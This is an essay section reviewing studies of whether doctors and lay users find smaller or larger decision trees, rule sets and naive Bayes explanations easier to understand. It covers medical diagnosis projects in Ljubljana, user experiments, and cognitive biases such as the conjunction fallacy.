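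CN2 guards against this by estimating a rule's accuracy as (P + 1) / (P + N + 2), where P is the number of patients the rule gets right and N the number it gets wrong. One rule for crystal-induced synovitis, a joint inflammation caused by crystals, covered 12 patients with the disease and 2 without it. Its accuracy on the records is 86%, which the formula reduces to 81%. A rule that covers one patient correctly drops from 100% to 67%. CN2 therefore ranks the broader rule higher, and broader rules usually have fewer conditions. As with pruning, the rules end up short because of a concern about reliability, and nobody asked readers how many conditions would be useful.

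Another rule for the same disease had four conditions: the patient is male, is over 46, has more than three painful joints, and has psoriasis. The expert said that many of the rules seemed unnatural because they left out much of the information needed for diagnosis. A rheumatologist might object to this rule's conditions as well as its length, because painful joints in somebody with psoriasis would make many doctors think first of psoriatic arthritis, a different disease.

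The researchers tried to improve the rules with the specialist's knowledge. The specialist named six groups of symptoms that are informative in combination. For example, inflammatory pain goes with morning stiffness of more than an hour, and degenerative pain with stiffness of an hour or less. The program LINUS turned these combinations into extra features that CN2 could use in its rules. The specialist's satisfaction rose, "but not substantially".

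This result is useful because the new features changed the content of the rules more directly than their length. If the only problem had been concepts foreign to a rheumatologist, adding the rheumatologist's own concepts should have made a bigger difference. CN2 may also have rarely chosen the new features, or six combinations may have been too few. Still, the result fits the view that the expert wanted more findings in each rule.

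### Trees with 20 leaves can also seem too small

A second physician made the same complaint about trees that most people would not call tiny. In *Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification applied to diagnosis of sport injuries*, Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues used the records of 118 patients injured in athletics or handball. Each record had 49 features, and the patients fell into 30 diagnostic groups, 11 of which contained only one patient.

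Two variants of ASSISTANT produced trees that averaged about 21 and 26 leaves. The physician felt that these trees used too few features and ignored significant information about the patient, and did not consider them transparent.

The size of the trees makes this less surprising. A tree with 26 leaves contains 25 yes-or-no questions. If it branches evenly, it reaches a diagnosis after at most five of them, so it uses at most five of the 49 recorded features for any one patient. Each leaf has only one first-choice diagnosis, so in a tree with 21 leaves, at least nine of the 30 injuries can never be the first choice. To the physician, such a tree was small compared with the problem, even though it was more than twice as long as the longest rule set that Lage and colleagues tested.

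The 21-leaf trees also seemed illogical to the physician, whereas the 26-leaf trees reproduced what the physician knew about the most important features and how they relate to each other. The two programs used different methods to choose their questions, so they chose substantially different features. The difference of five leaves is unlikely to explain the physician's judgment. Kononenko writes in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis* that the method behind the 26-leaf trees also gave more human-like trees in several other diagnostic tasks.

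Zelič and colleagues suspected that the problem was partly that a single tree had to distinguish all 30 diagnoses. They suggested building a separate tree for each diagnosis, to distinguish that injury from everything else. These trees had an average of 3.2 leaves, or about two questions each. They were much smaller than the trees that doctors had found uninformative, although the 30 together had almost 100 leaves. The researchers planned to find out whether the separate trees explained diagnoses better.

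### Explanations that use every finding

Both the rheumatology and sports projects led the researchers towards naive Bayes, which combines evidence from every feature. Lavrač says that researchers studied naive Bayes as a way of explaining diagnoses because physicians disliked short trees and short rules.

The method starts with the prior probability of a diagnosis, P(c), which is roughly the share of all patients who have it. For each finding v, it then looks up P(c|v), the probability of the diagnosis among patients with that finding. The information gain of the finding is

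log₂ P(c|v) − log₂ P(c),

measured in bits. It is positive if the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. One bit corresponds to a doubling or a halving. (Programs that learn trees use "information gain" for something slightly different, the average drop in entropy that a question produces.)

Take an invented patient who may have gout, in a clinic where 10% of patients have it.

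| Finding | Probability of gout given this finding | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain began suddenly at night | 0.20 | +1 bit |
| Swollen big toe | 0.40 | +2 bits |
| Under 40 | 0.05 | −1 bit |

The total is +2 bits, so the score for gout doubles twice, from 0.1 to 0.4. To turn scores into probabilities, the program does the same calculation for the other possible diagnoses and divides each score by the sum of all of them. If the only alternative is "no gout", with a prior of 0.9, the three findings reduce its score to about 0.56. The probability of gout is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.56), or about 42%.

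The doctor sees the findings for and against the diagnosis, with a number showing how much each one counted. According to Kononenko, physicians felt this was close to how they make diagnoses, by adding up the evidence on each side. They also liked that the explanation used all the available information. The sports physician gave the same two reasons.

Kononenko prints an explanation of this kind for a patient with a broken hip, whom the program correctly expected to recover without complications. It has 15 rows and covers 17 findings, because this version of the method can treat two related findings as one. Some of the rows are:

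| Finding | Bits for (+) or against (−) "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Joint replacement, with anticoagulant drugs | +0.63 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| More than 10 days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Female | −0.19 |
| Aged 70 to 80 | +0.07 |
| No additional injuries | 0.00 |

Over all 15 rows, the evidence for an uncomplicated recovery comes to 2.01 bits and the evidence against it to 1.03. The difference of 0.98 bits almost doubles the score. Seven of the rows contribute less than 0.1 bits each, so a program designed to produce small models would drop them and barely change the prediction. But these rows still give the doctor information. The row for additional injuries shows that the program evaluated them and gave them no weight, whereas a tree would leave them out.

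A long explanation can also expose patterns that need checking and that a tree with three questions might never show. In the table, waiting more than ten days for the operation counts in favour of a good recovery. Surgeons normally try to operate on a broken hip within a day or two, so a doctor who read that row would have a reason to ask where the pattern came from. The developers of the pneumonia model did the same when they found that asthma appeared to protect patients.

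Naive Bayes treats findings as independent once the diagnosis is known, so it counts a fact twice if two findings record it, and its explanations don't reveal this. In the gout example, entering the swollen toe under two names raises the probability of gout from 42% to 81%. Kononenko thinks this is less of a problem in medicine than elsewhere because physicians try to define independent features, but an explanation that lists all the evidence can still look more thorough than it is.

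Kononenko also acknowledges that experts can use only so much detail. In a task unrelated to medicine, rules extracted from a neural network averaged more than 30 conditions each, compared with two for rules from C4.5. Kononenko considers the longer rules too complicated to be much use to a domain expert. Yet the hip explanation has 17 findings, and physicians rated explanations of that kind as very good. This is probably because people read the two differently. A rule applies only if all of its 30 conditions hold, and nothing in it shows which ones matter most, so the reader has to get through them all. With a table of evidence, a doctor in a hurry can look at just the three largest numbers.

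Kononenko compared seven algorithms and rated decision trees above naive Bayes for the transparency of the whole model, but below it for explaining individual decisions. To learn how naive Bayes diagnoses patients in general, a doctor would have to read a table of conditional probabilities for every finding and every diagnosis, which is much longer than a tree.

### How much the complaints prove

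There may be more published statements of this complaint than there were doctors who made it. Kononenko writes that "in many cases" physicians feel that pruned trees describe the diagnoses poorly, but cites only the 1989 rheumatology study for this. Lavrač says that physicians frequently dislike such trees, and Zelič and colleagues say the same in almost the same words. Lavrač was an author of both papers, and Kononenko was an author of both the 1989 study and the sports study. The specific cases involve one physician in sports medicine and one or two experts in rheumatology, because the same person may have judged both the CN2 rules and the trees. Freitas and later writers who cite several of these papers are mostly citing the same few people.

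None of the cases was a controlled comparison. The rheumatologist had chosen the additions and knew which trees were enlarged, and people tend to like things they helped make. The additions were also the branches that seemed to be missing, so they made the tree larger and brought it closer to the rheumatologist's own view of the disease. Neurologists who rated rules for detecting dementia also cared whether the conditions agreed with what they knew.

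In the sports study, the physician compared trees with naive Bayes, which was more accurate. Naive Bayes was right for 69% of patients in the main tests, and the two kinds of tree were right for 58% and 63%. On 20 new patients, naive Bayes was right 70% of the time and the better kind of tree 47%. For one patient with a muscle injury, naive Bayes gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 92% and the tree gave it 4%. A physician who had seen results like these might well have preferred naive Bayes even if its explanations had been no better.

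A fairer test would give a dozen rheumatologists pruned and unpruned trees without telling them which was which. Some trees could have extra branches chosen by a specialist, and others the same number chosen at random. If the rheumatologists preferred both kinds of larger tree, size itself would matter. If they preferred only the first kind, they would be responding to the content. The experimenters could also count the mistakes the doctors made with each tree, which none of the Ljubljana studies appears to have done.

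The rheumatologist said that the pruned trees didn't tell enough, and the sports physician said that they ignored significant information. Both doctors were complaining that the trees were an inadequate basis for a decision, not that they were hard to follow. In the terms of Fürnkranz and colleagues, they found the trees implausible. If comprehensibility means applying a model to new patients without mistakes, their complaints are no evidence against small trees, and the pruned trees might well score better.

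That reply works less well for other tasks. The sports physician, or at least the researchers, used the word "transparent", and a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know what the program did with the other findings. The pruned tree doesn't contain that information. Bratko thought the real purpose was often to learn about a disease, and a tree that leaves out most of the disease's signs is clearly less useful for that.

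The rheumatology case involves only one specialist, but unlike the participants in most of the online experiments, the specialist knew the subject and was judging a model of real patients. The specialist wanted the pruned branches back even after hearing that the researchers had removed them to make the trees more accurate. One case can't show how common this preference is among doctors, but it refutes the claim that a smaller tree always suits its reader better.

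### Short scores that doctors do use

Simple scores are common in hospitals, which suggests that doctors don't generally dislike short models. One of the best known, CURB-65, helps doctors decide how to treat pneumonia. A patient gets one point each for confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, 30 or more breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older. A total of 0 or 1 suggests that the patient can probably go home, and 3 or more suggests severe pneumonia. British guidelines recommend the score, and a doctor can remember it. Midwives and doctors have used the Apgar score, which adds up five signs in a newborn baby, since the 1950s.

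CURB-65 is hardly larger than the clinic's tree, and both test whether the patient is 65 or older and whether they take 30 or more breaths a minute. So the number of features can't be the whole reason the rheumatologist and the sports physician found their trees inadequate.

For one thing, the scores have a more limited purpose. CURB-65 estimates how dangerous a case of pneumonia is after a doctor has diagnosed it. Under the guidelines, doctors should combine the estimate with their own judgement, so it doesn't have to account for everything they know about the patient. The trees in Ljubljana had to choose between eight groups of diseases or 30 groups of injuries, and a specialist would naturally compare them with a full diagnosis.

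Doctors also know where the scores come from. Researchers have tested CURB-65 on patients in many hospitals, and its five items are signs that any doctor would expect in a very ill patient. The rheumatologist had no such history to rely on. A score can also stay the same for 20 years. Lavrač adds that a small change in the data often rearranges a learned tree completely, which makes physicians trust it less.

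A short model can also hold more information than its size indicates. Lavrač prints a tree that predicts how patients will do after a severe head injury using only two features, the number of abnormalities on a brain scan and the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale. That score sums up how well the patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. It counts as one feature, but a doctor who uses the scale every day knows what observations are behind it. The scale is a familiar concept to such a doctor, unlike the invented concepts that slowed down participants in the study by Lage and colleagues.

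There are also practical reasons to keep medical models short. One of Kononenko's requirements for a medical program is that it can make a reliable diagnosis from few tests, because tests cost money, take time and sometimes harm patients. Decision trees did well here, but naive Bayes failed. A doctor who wants every finding in the explanation may be happy to read 49 rows when the data are already in the record, but probably would not order 49 tests to fill them in.

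## Lay-user studies cited in favour of larger models

The specialists in Ljubljana may have wanted longer trees because they knew so much about their patients' diseases. Freitas argued that people without such expertise can also find larger models easier to understand, and cited two studies from 2011. If Freitas is right, small size is a doubtful goal even for models meant for the general public.

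Researchers have relied heavily on the two studies because they had little else to cite. In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained, in a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues quote, that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of several models they found easier to understand. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave 51 people a model and tested how well they could answer questions with it. Neither group had expert knowledge of the subject. Later writers disagree about what the studies found.

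### Ranking models of contact lenses and labour contracts

In *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, Allahyari and Lavesson used two small datasets often used to try out learning programs. Contact Lenses has 24 records and four features: a patient's age group, whether they are short-sighted or long-sighted, whether they have astigmatism, and whether they produce a normal amount of tears. The task is to predict whether an optician should fit hard lenses, soft lenses or none. Labor covers 57 Canadian labour contracts, with 16 features such as the first-year pay rise, the working hours and the number of public holidays. The task is to predict whether a contract is good or bad. Allahyari and Lavesson expected the students to know something about jobs and very little about fitting lenses.

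Six algorithms produced the models, some of which were decision trees and others rules. The students compared the models in pairs, and Allahyari and Lavesson turned these comparisons into a ranking using the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s to help groups make complicated decisions. A family choosing a car, for example, would compare criteria such as price, safety and comfort in pairs to find out how much each matters to them, then compare the cars in pairs on each criterion. A study of understandability has only one criterion, so it needs only the comparisons between options.

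Each comparison gets a number from 1 (no difference) to 9 (an extreme difference). Suppose a student compares three models of the clinic's admissions and finds the four-leaf tree twice as understandable as the five-leaf tree, and each tree four times as understandable as the rule list. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals, so the rule list scores 1/4 against either tree.

| | Four-leaf tree | Five-leaf tree | Rule list | Geometric mean | Weight |
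|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-leaf tree | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| Five-leaf tree | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.34 |
| Rule list | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives the weights, which add up to 1. (Saaty's own method takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same result when there are three options.)

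This student's answers are slightly inconsistent. The student rated the four-leaf tree twice as good as the five-leaf tree, and the five-leaf tree four times as good as the rule list. The four-leaf tree should then be eight times as good as the rule list, but the student said four. The method measures inconsistency as a percentage of that of random answers, and analysts usually accept anything below 10%. The student's answers come to about 5%.

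Pairwise comparison is a sensible way to collect opinions because people find it much easier to say which of two models is clearer than to give each a mark out of ten. But the weights are only relative, so three models that nobody can follow would still get weights that add up to 1. Combining many people's answers can also hide disagreement. If half the students find a large tree three times as understandable as a small one and the other half find the reverse, the geometric mean is 1, the same as if nobody saw any difference. Some critics also think the method's rankings can be arbitrary, partly because adding an option can change the order of the others.

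### Opposite results on the two datasets

Students generally found decision trees more understandable than rules. Allahyari and Lavesson then compared each model's understandability weight with its size. In their abstract, they report a negative correlation on at least one of the two datasets, meaning that students found larger models less understandable. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, that dataset was Contact Lenses. On Labor, students found the larger models more understandable.

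Freitas's account of Labor is correct, but it covers only half of the study, and the other half supports small models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe both results, but under the heading "Larger Models are More Interpretable". Piltaver and colleagues mistakenly cite the negative correlation as a reason to distrust measures based on size, and connect it with people's dislike of oversimplified models. But those measures are based on a negative correlation between size and comprehensibility, so the Labor result would have suited their argument much better.

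None of the models can have been very large. A tree with one leaf per record would have only 24 leaves for Contact Lenses and 57 for Labor, and learning algorithms normally stop long before that. One of the six algorithms was J48, a version of C4.5, which by default learns a four-leaf tree from Contact Lenses and a three-leaf tree from Labor. ID3, another of the six, doesn't prune, and its tree for Contact Lenses needs nine leaves to classify all 24 records correctly. If the students saw trees like these, "larger" meant something like nine leaves instead of four, and the result for Labor doesn't show whether people would prefer 100 leaves to ten.

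### Why students may have preferred larger models of contracts

Allahyari and Lavesson attribute the difference between the datasets to students' prior knowledge. Students knew nothing about lenses, which made a complex model harder to understand. The researchers suggest that larger models may have helped with contracts by "providing more steps and including more attributes for each decision step".

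J48's three-leaf tree for Labor shows what they may mean. It classes a contract as bad if pay rises by 2.5% or less in the first year. If pay rises by more, the contract is good if it includes more than ten public holidays and bad otherwise. The tree is easy to follow, but a student who has had a job will wonder about the working hours and the pension. A contract with a 3% rise, 11 holidays and a 60-hour week would count as good. A larger tree that also included hours would be closer to how the student thinks about jobs. A tree for contact lenses could leave out something just as important, and most students wouldn't notice.

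Piltaver and colleagues offer the related explanation that the trees were simple and probably conflicted with what the students knew. Allahyari and Lavesson's explanation is that small trees did badly because they lacked information, in which case adding almost any relevant feature should help. But if the trees did badly because they contradicted common sense, a small tree that agreed with common sense would do just as well as a large one.

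The datasets also differ in more than prior knowledge. Labor has four times as many features as Contact Lenses, so its small models leave out a larger share of them, and its predictions have two possible values instead of three. With only two datasets, any of these differences could explain why the results went in opposite directions. Allahyari and Lavesson also estimated the students' knowledge of each subject from what students could be expected to know.

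The small number of models is another weakness. If each algorithm supplied one model per dataset, each correlation is based on six points. Having 100 students makes each model's score more reliable but doesn't add any models. With six points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach the usual level of statistical significance. The models also differed in type, and students preferred trees to rules, so a dataset on which the trees happened to be larger than the rule sets would seem to show a preference for larger models.

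Finally, the ranking measures perceived understandability, which can differ from performance. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), finance professionals and AI researchers rated three kinds of simplified rule as easier to understand than a more complicated formula. Yet with each of the four versions, they correctly answered 92% to 100% of the questions about how a feature affected the prediction. Likewise, although the students preferred larger models of contracts, they might have been able to use smaller ones just as well, or even slightly better.

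### Conflicting accounts of an experiment on credit scoring

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues gave participants credit-scoring models, which predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. They measured whether participants answered questions correctly, how long they took and how confident they were.

The models came in four formats: decision tables, decision trees with two branches per question, and two kinds of rules. Propositional rules test one feature in each condition, like the clinic's rule "IF oxygen is below 92% THEN admit". Oblique rules combine several features in one condition. The clinic's points system, written as an oblique rule, would be "IF 2 × low oxygen + aged 65 or older + fast breathing is at least 2 THEN admit", where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

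Decision tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and participants voted them the easiest to use. Piltaver and colleagues add that logical questions, such as whether a statement agrees with the model, were much harder for people than classifying a new case. Participants could also tell which questions were difficult. Huysmans and colleagues had expected different formats to suit different kinds of question, but found only limited support for this.

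Later writers disagree about the effect of size. Freitas says that comprehensibility rose as models became larger. Piltaver and colleagues say instead that people gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less confident with larger models. *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) also reports that accuracy and confidence fell. Fürnkranz and colleagues agree, and add that Huysmans and colleagues concluded that smaller models tend to be more comprehensible and that models beyond a certain complexity have limited practical use.

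The abstract covers only the comparison of formats, so it doesn't settle the matter. Having three accounts against one isn't conclusive either, because writers sometimes copy each other's summaries, as may have happened with the doctors in Ljubljana. The accounts by Piltaver and Fürnkranz describe the three effects in almost the same words, but Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention that the relationship was weaker in parts of the study, and that Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether participants knew anything about the subject. These details would be hard to get from someone else's one-sentence summary. Accuracy and confidence therefore more likely fell with size, which would make the experiment evidence for small models.

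The success of decision tables might explain why somebody would conclude that larger models are easier to understand. A table often takes up more space than the equivalent rules. The clinic's policy fills eight rows as a full table, but needs only two rules and a default as a rule set, and a single condition as an oblique rule. A comparison between formats could therefore find that the bulkiest was the easiest to use, even if the same data showed that large tables and trees were harder to use than small ones. Shrinking a tree doesn't change its format, so only the comparison of sizes within a format tests what an algorithm does when it shrinks one.

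The same caution applies to *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), in which people answered questions about a model of diabetes risk using either a decision tree or a rule list. They were at least as accurate with the tree, although it was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant. On one question, people had to see that only the first three lines of the rule list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. Only 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. The branches of a tree show which conditions have already failed, whereas the reader of a rule list has to keep track of them. The participants, who all knew some programming, did better with a larger model of a clearer type, but this gives no reason to think that a still larger tree would have helped them more.

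### A music recommender with 100 trees

Some of the best evidence that people can benefit from more information comes from a study in which the model stayed the same size. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) examined how explanations affect people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how a system works. They built a program that recommended songs. It first found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose taste was most similar to the participant's, and took artists from their playlists. Then 100 decision trees voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like, based on features such as tempo and energy.

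The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it. The explanations varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the program) and completeness (how much of the program they covered).

| Explanation | Reason given for the song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the program |
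|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with one question that imitated the 100 | 15 | Yes |

Each participant's mental-model score was the number of correct statements they made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the fullest explanations got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium ones were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to work best. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the program selected songs.

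Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. But when explanations were oversimplified to the point of very low soundness, participants found them more mentally demanding and stopped trusting them. A tree with one question is about as easy to read as a model can be, but these participants had to reconcile a reason such as "the song has a fast tempo" with other sheets describing a much more elaborate program.

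This was a small, qualitative study, with four or five people per explanation. If the explanations had made no difference, three or more of the top four scores would still have been in a single group about 12% of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the fullest explanations, because people who had read more about the program could make more correct statements about it. This can't fully explain the higher scores, though, since people with the low-soundness explanations received the same overview and mostly scored lower.

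The more important limitation for anyone citing this study in favour of larger models is that all participants used the same program. The one-question tree was a poor explanation because the program used 100 trees. If the program had been a one-question tree, showing that question would have been a completely truthful explanation, and most people would probably have understood it. The study is a good argument against describing a complicated system as though it were simple, but it doesn't show that people would understand a complicated system better than a simple one. Even the participants with the fullest explanations saw only a few of the 100 trees.

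### One reason or two

Liedeker and colleagues also varied the length of explanations but not the model, and had far more participants. They asked 280 people online to rate explanations of a neural network's credit-risk predictions. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features of the borrower. The simplest type had the form "Because X, the prediction is P". A second type described a change that would have led to a different prediction. The most complicated type combined a change that would make no difference with another change ("Even if X were different, but Y were different, the prediction would still be P").

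Fewer than 75% of the understandability ratings for explanations with one feature were positive, compared with more than 80% for longer explanations. Explanations with two features did slightly better than those with three. About 35% of people thought one feature gave them enough detail, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three.

The best length depended on the type of explanation. The "because" explanations became more understandable with each added feature, while the most complicated type became less so. This fits the idea that people want more reasons until the sentence becomes hard to follow. Like the students' rankings, though, these results are opinions, and none of the explanations was long. A bank that tells a rejected applicant only "because of the duration of the loan" has probably told them too little, but the results don't support listing 15 features.

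### What is left of the claim

The claim that lay users find larger models easier to understand now rests mainly on the Labor dataset, where students who knew something about the subject preferred the larger of several small models. This disproves the idea that removing parts always makes a model seem clearer to non-experts. But the same students preferred smaller models on the Contact Lenses dataset, and if most accounts of the credit-scoring experiment are right, people performed worse as models grew. A 2016 experiment by Piltaver and colleagues also found that larger decision trees were harder to use.

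The Labor result could still be important, because many models for the public concern things that people know about, such as jobs, rent or school places. Piltaver and colleagues note that both 2011 studies used homogeneous groups of students, so other people might react differently. A better experiment would show a more varied group several trees for labour contracts, from three leaves to perhaps 50, and ask them questions with right answers as well as asking for their opinions. Half would see the features' real names and half would see only letters. If larger trees did better with real names and worse with letters, that would be strong evidence that people's knowledge of the subject makes the extra branches useful.

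## Preferring a model and being able to use it

Much of the evidence for larger models comes from people's preferences. The rheumatology specialist liked the enlarged trees better, and Allahyari and Lavesson's students ranked models by how understandable they seemed. Much of the evidence for smaller models comes from measuring performance, as when Slack, Lage, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and their colleagues gave people problems with right answers. Both sides can therefore be right, since a doctor might make fewer mistakes with the clinic's four-leaf tree and still prefer one with 12 leaves.

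The split has exceptions. Lage's participants also rated long rule sets as harder to use, and the students preferred small models for the contact lens data. But the split still raises the questions of why anybody would prefer a longer model and how much weight that preference should get.

### Elephants and mushrooms

Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, people may find a longer rule more plausible. In one of their examples, the rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" separates elephants from all other animals, but somebody who had never seen an elephant would learn little from it. Adding the great size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better idea of the animal. Learning programs usually produce rules like the one about the trunk, because they stop adding conditions once a rule excludes everything else.

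The same thing happens with a well-known dataset of 8,124 edible and poisonous mushrooms. A standard method starts with the rule that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, which covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another method, which gives more weight to keeping poisonous mushrooms covered as it adds conditions, starts with a rule that has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. That rule covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rules look more convincing. Not everybody will agree, because a foul smell seems a better reason to avoid a mushroom than a white veil does.

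### Asking 390 people which rule they believed

To find out what other people thought, the researchers collected 2,958 judgments in five experiments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The rules concerned mushrooms, traffic deaths in different countries, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose these subjects because people would understand the rules without knowing which were true.

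In the main task, workers saw a short rule and a longer one and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale. The two rules usually covered similar numbers of cases and were about equally accurate. Workers first had to pass a quiz. Some of its questions showed the same rule twice with its conditions in a different order, so workers should have had no preference.

The first experiment, with 1,002 of the judgments, tested the effect of length. The table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 0 if length made no difference and positive if workers tended to prefer longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

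| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Length and preference (τ) | After a test on the word "and" (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | –0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | –0.01 | |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Workers preferred longer rules for two of the four subjects, cities and mushrooms, and length made no significant difference for the other two. This counts against the assumption that people naturally prefer short explanations, but it is only modest evidence that they prefer long ones. The strongest result comes from just ten pairs of mushroom rules, each judged 25 times. The analysis treats those 250 answers as independent, so a few unusual pairs could have had a large effect on the result.

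The workers also never had to apply a rule to a mushroom or a city, so the experiment can't show whether longer rules lead to more mistakes.

### Why more conditions can seem more probable

One possible reason for the preference is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983 with a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the feminist bank teller.

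This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 out of 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance, and the description of Linda fits a feminist better than a bank teller.

Rules have the same limit. One rule in the film experiment predicted bad ratings for English-language films and covered 995 films. A longer version also required that the film came out in 2010, and it covered 55. Adding a condition can never increase the number of films a rule covers. But if the extra condition fits a reader's idea of a bad film, the longer rule may still seem more likely to be true.

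Preferring a longer rule isn't always a fallacy, though, because a rule that covers fewer cases can be right about a larger share of them. In the clinic, doctors admitted 18 of the 20 patients with low oxygen, or 90%. Suppose that 12 of the 20 also breathed fast. Adding fast breathing to the rule raises its accuracy to 100% if doctors admitted all 12, but lowers it to 83% if the 12 include the two patients who went home. The researchers had mostly matched the rules for accuracy, so the workers couldn't have gained much accuracy by choosing longer ones. The researchers had also matched the rules for coverage, so choosing the longer rule wasn't a logical error like the one about Linda.

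People may also misread "and". Somebody who invites friends and colleagues to a party usually means both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. A worker who reads a rule this way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases. In the second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added quiz questions that tested whether workers understood "and" in its logical sense. Among workers who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened somewhat for mushrooms.

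This suggests that misreading explains part of the effect. But the new quiz also raised the share of people excluded for failing, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful in general, so their preferences could have differed for reasons other than misreading.

### Percentages, relevance and familiarity

The third experiment showed workers how well each film rule had performed. The short rule about English-language films was correct for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The version limited to 2010 was correct for 29 of 55, or 53%. Chance could easily explain that difference, since it could move a percentage based on only 55 films by six or seven points. Yet workers tended to prefer rules with higher percentages (τ = 0.24), and the number of films behind the percentage had no significant effect on their preferences.

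Psychologists call this insensitivity to sample size. The program CN2 corrects for small numbers of cases when it compares rules, but these workers did not. Showing people accuracy figures could therefore make them favour long rules that fit the records well but are based on few cases.

For the fourth experiment, other workers rated how relevant each condition was. People tended to prefer a rule if its most relevant condition had a high rating, except when the rules were about traffic deaths. For mushrooms, they preferred rules whose conditions were less relevant on average. Both results make sense if one convincing condition is enough to make people prefer a rule, even when it also has several weak ones. A longer rule has more chances to include a convincing condition.

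The last experiment tested whether people prefer conditions they recognise. The researchers estimated familiarity from the number and importance of Wikipedia links to each condition's article. They found no significant effect. They acknowledge that they had no expert participants and no psychologist to help design the study, and recommend repeating it in other domains.

### Feeling that one understands

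People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood how everyday things work, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them and then rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

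In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of a model. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk that the borrower would default. The predictions came from 100 decision trees. The explanation coloured each detail about a borrower red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it.

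The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After seeing the coloured explanations | 4.75 |
| After describing how the model works | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions they got right | 3.64 |

On average, they answered 2.66 of the 8 test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings fell only after they saw their results, and ended lower than they had started. Another 40 people, supervised by a researcher, spent longer on the explanations but averaged only 2.85 correct answers. Chromik and colleagues didn't test people before showing them the explanations, so the explanations may have helped a little. But if the study had stopped at the second rating, the explanations would have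 seemed much more helpful than they were.

These explanations were small, with at most seven coloured cells for each loan. Inflated ratings can therefore favour simple explanations as easily as complicated ones. Xuan, Small and colleagues found further evidence of this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 lay users four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk, including the whole model and a bar chart of each feature's importance. Participants judged some statements that the explanation settled and others that it left open, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

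With the bar chart, 68% of people correctly judged the statement that the chart gave enough information to settle, compared with 50% with the whole model. But a chart showing that glucose is the most important feature doesn't indicate whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, and most people thought they could tell. People who made this kind of mistake were more confident than those who saw that the information was missing. Participants also found the bar chart easier to understand than the whole model.

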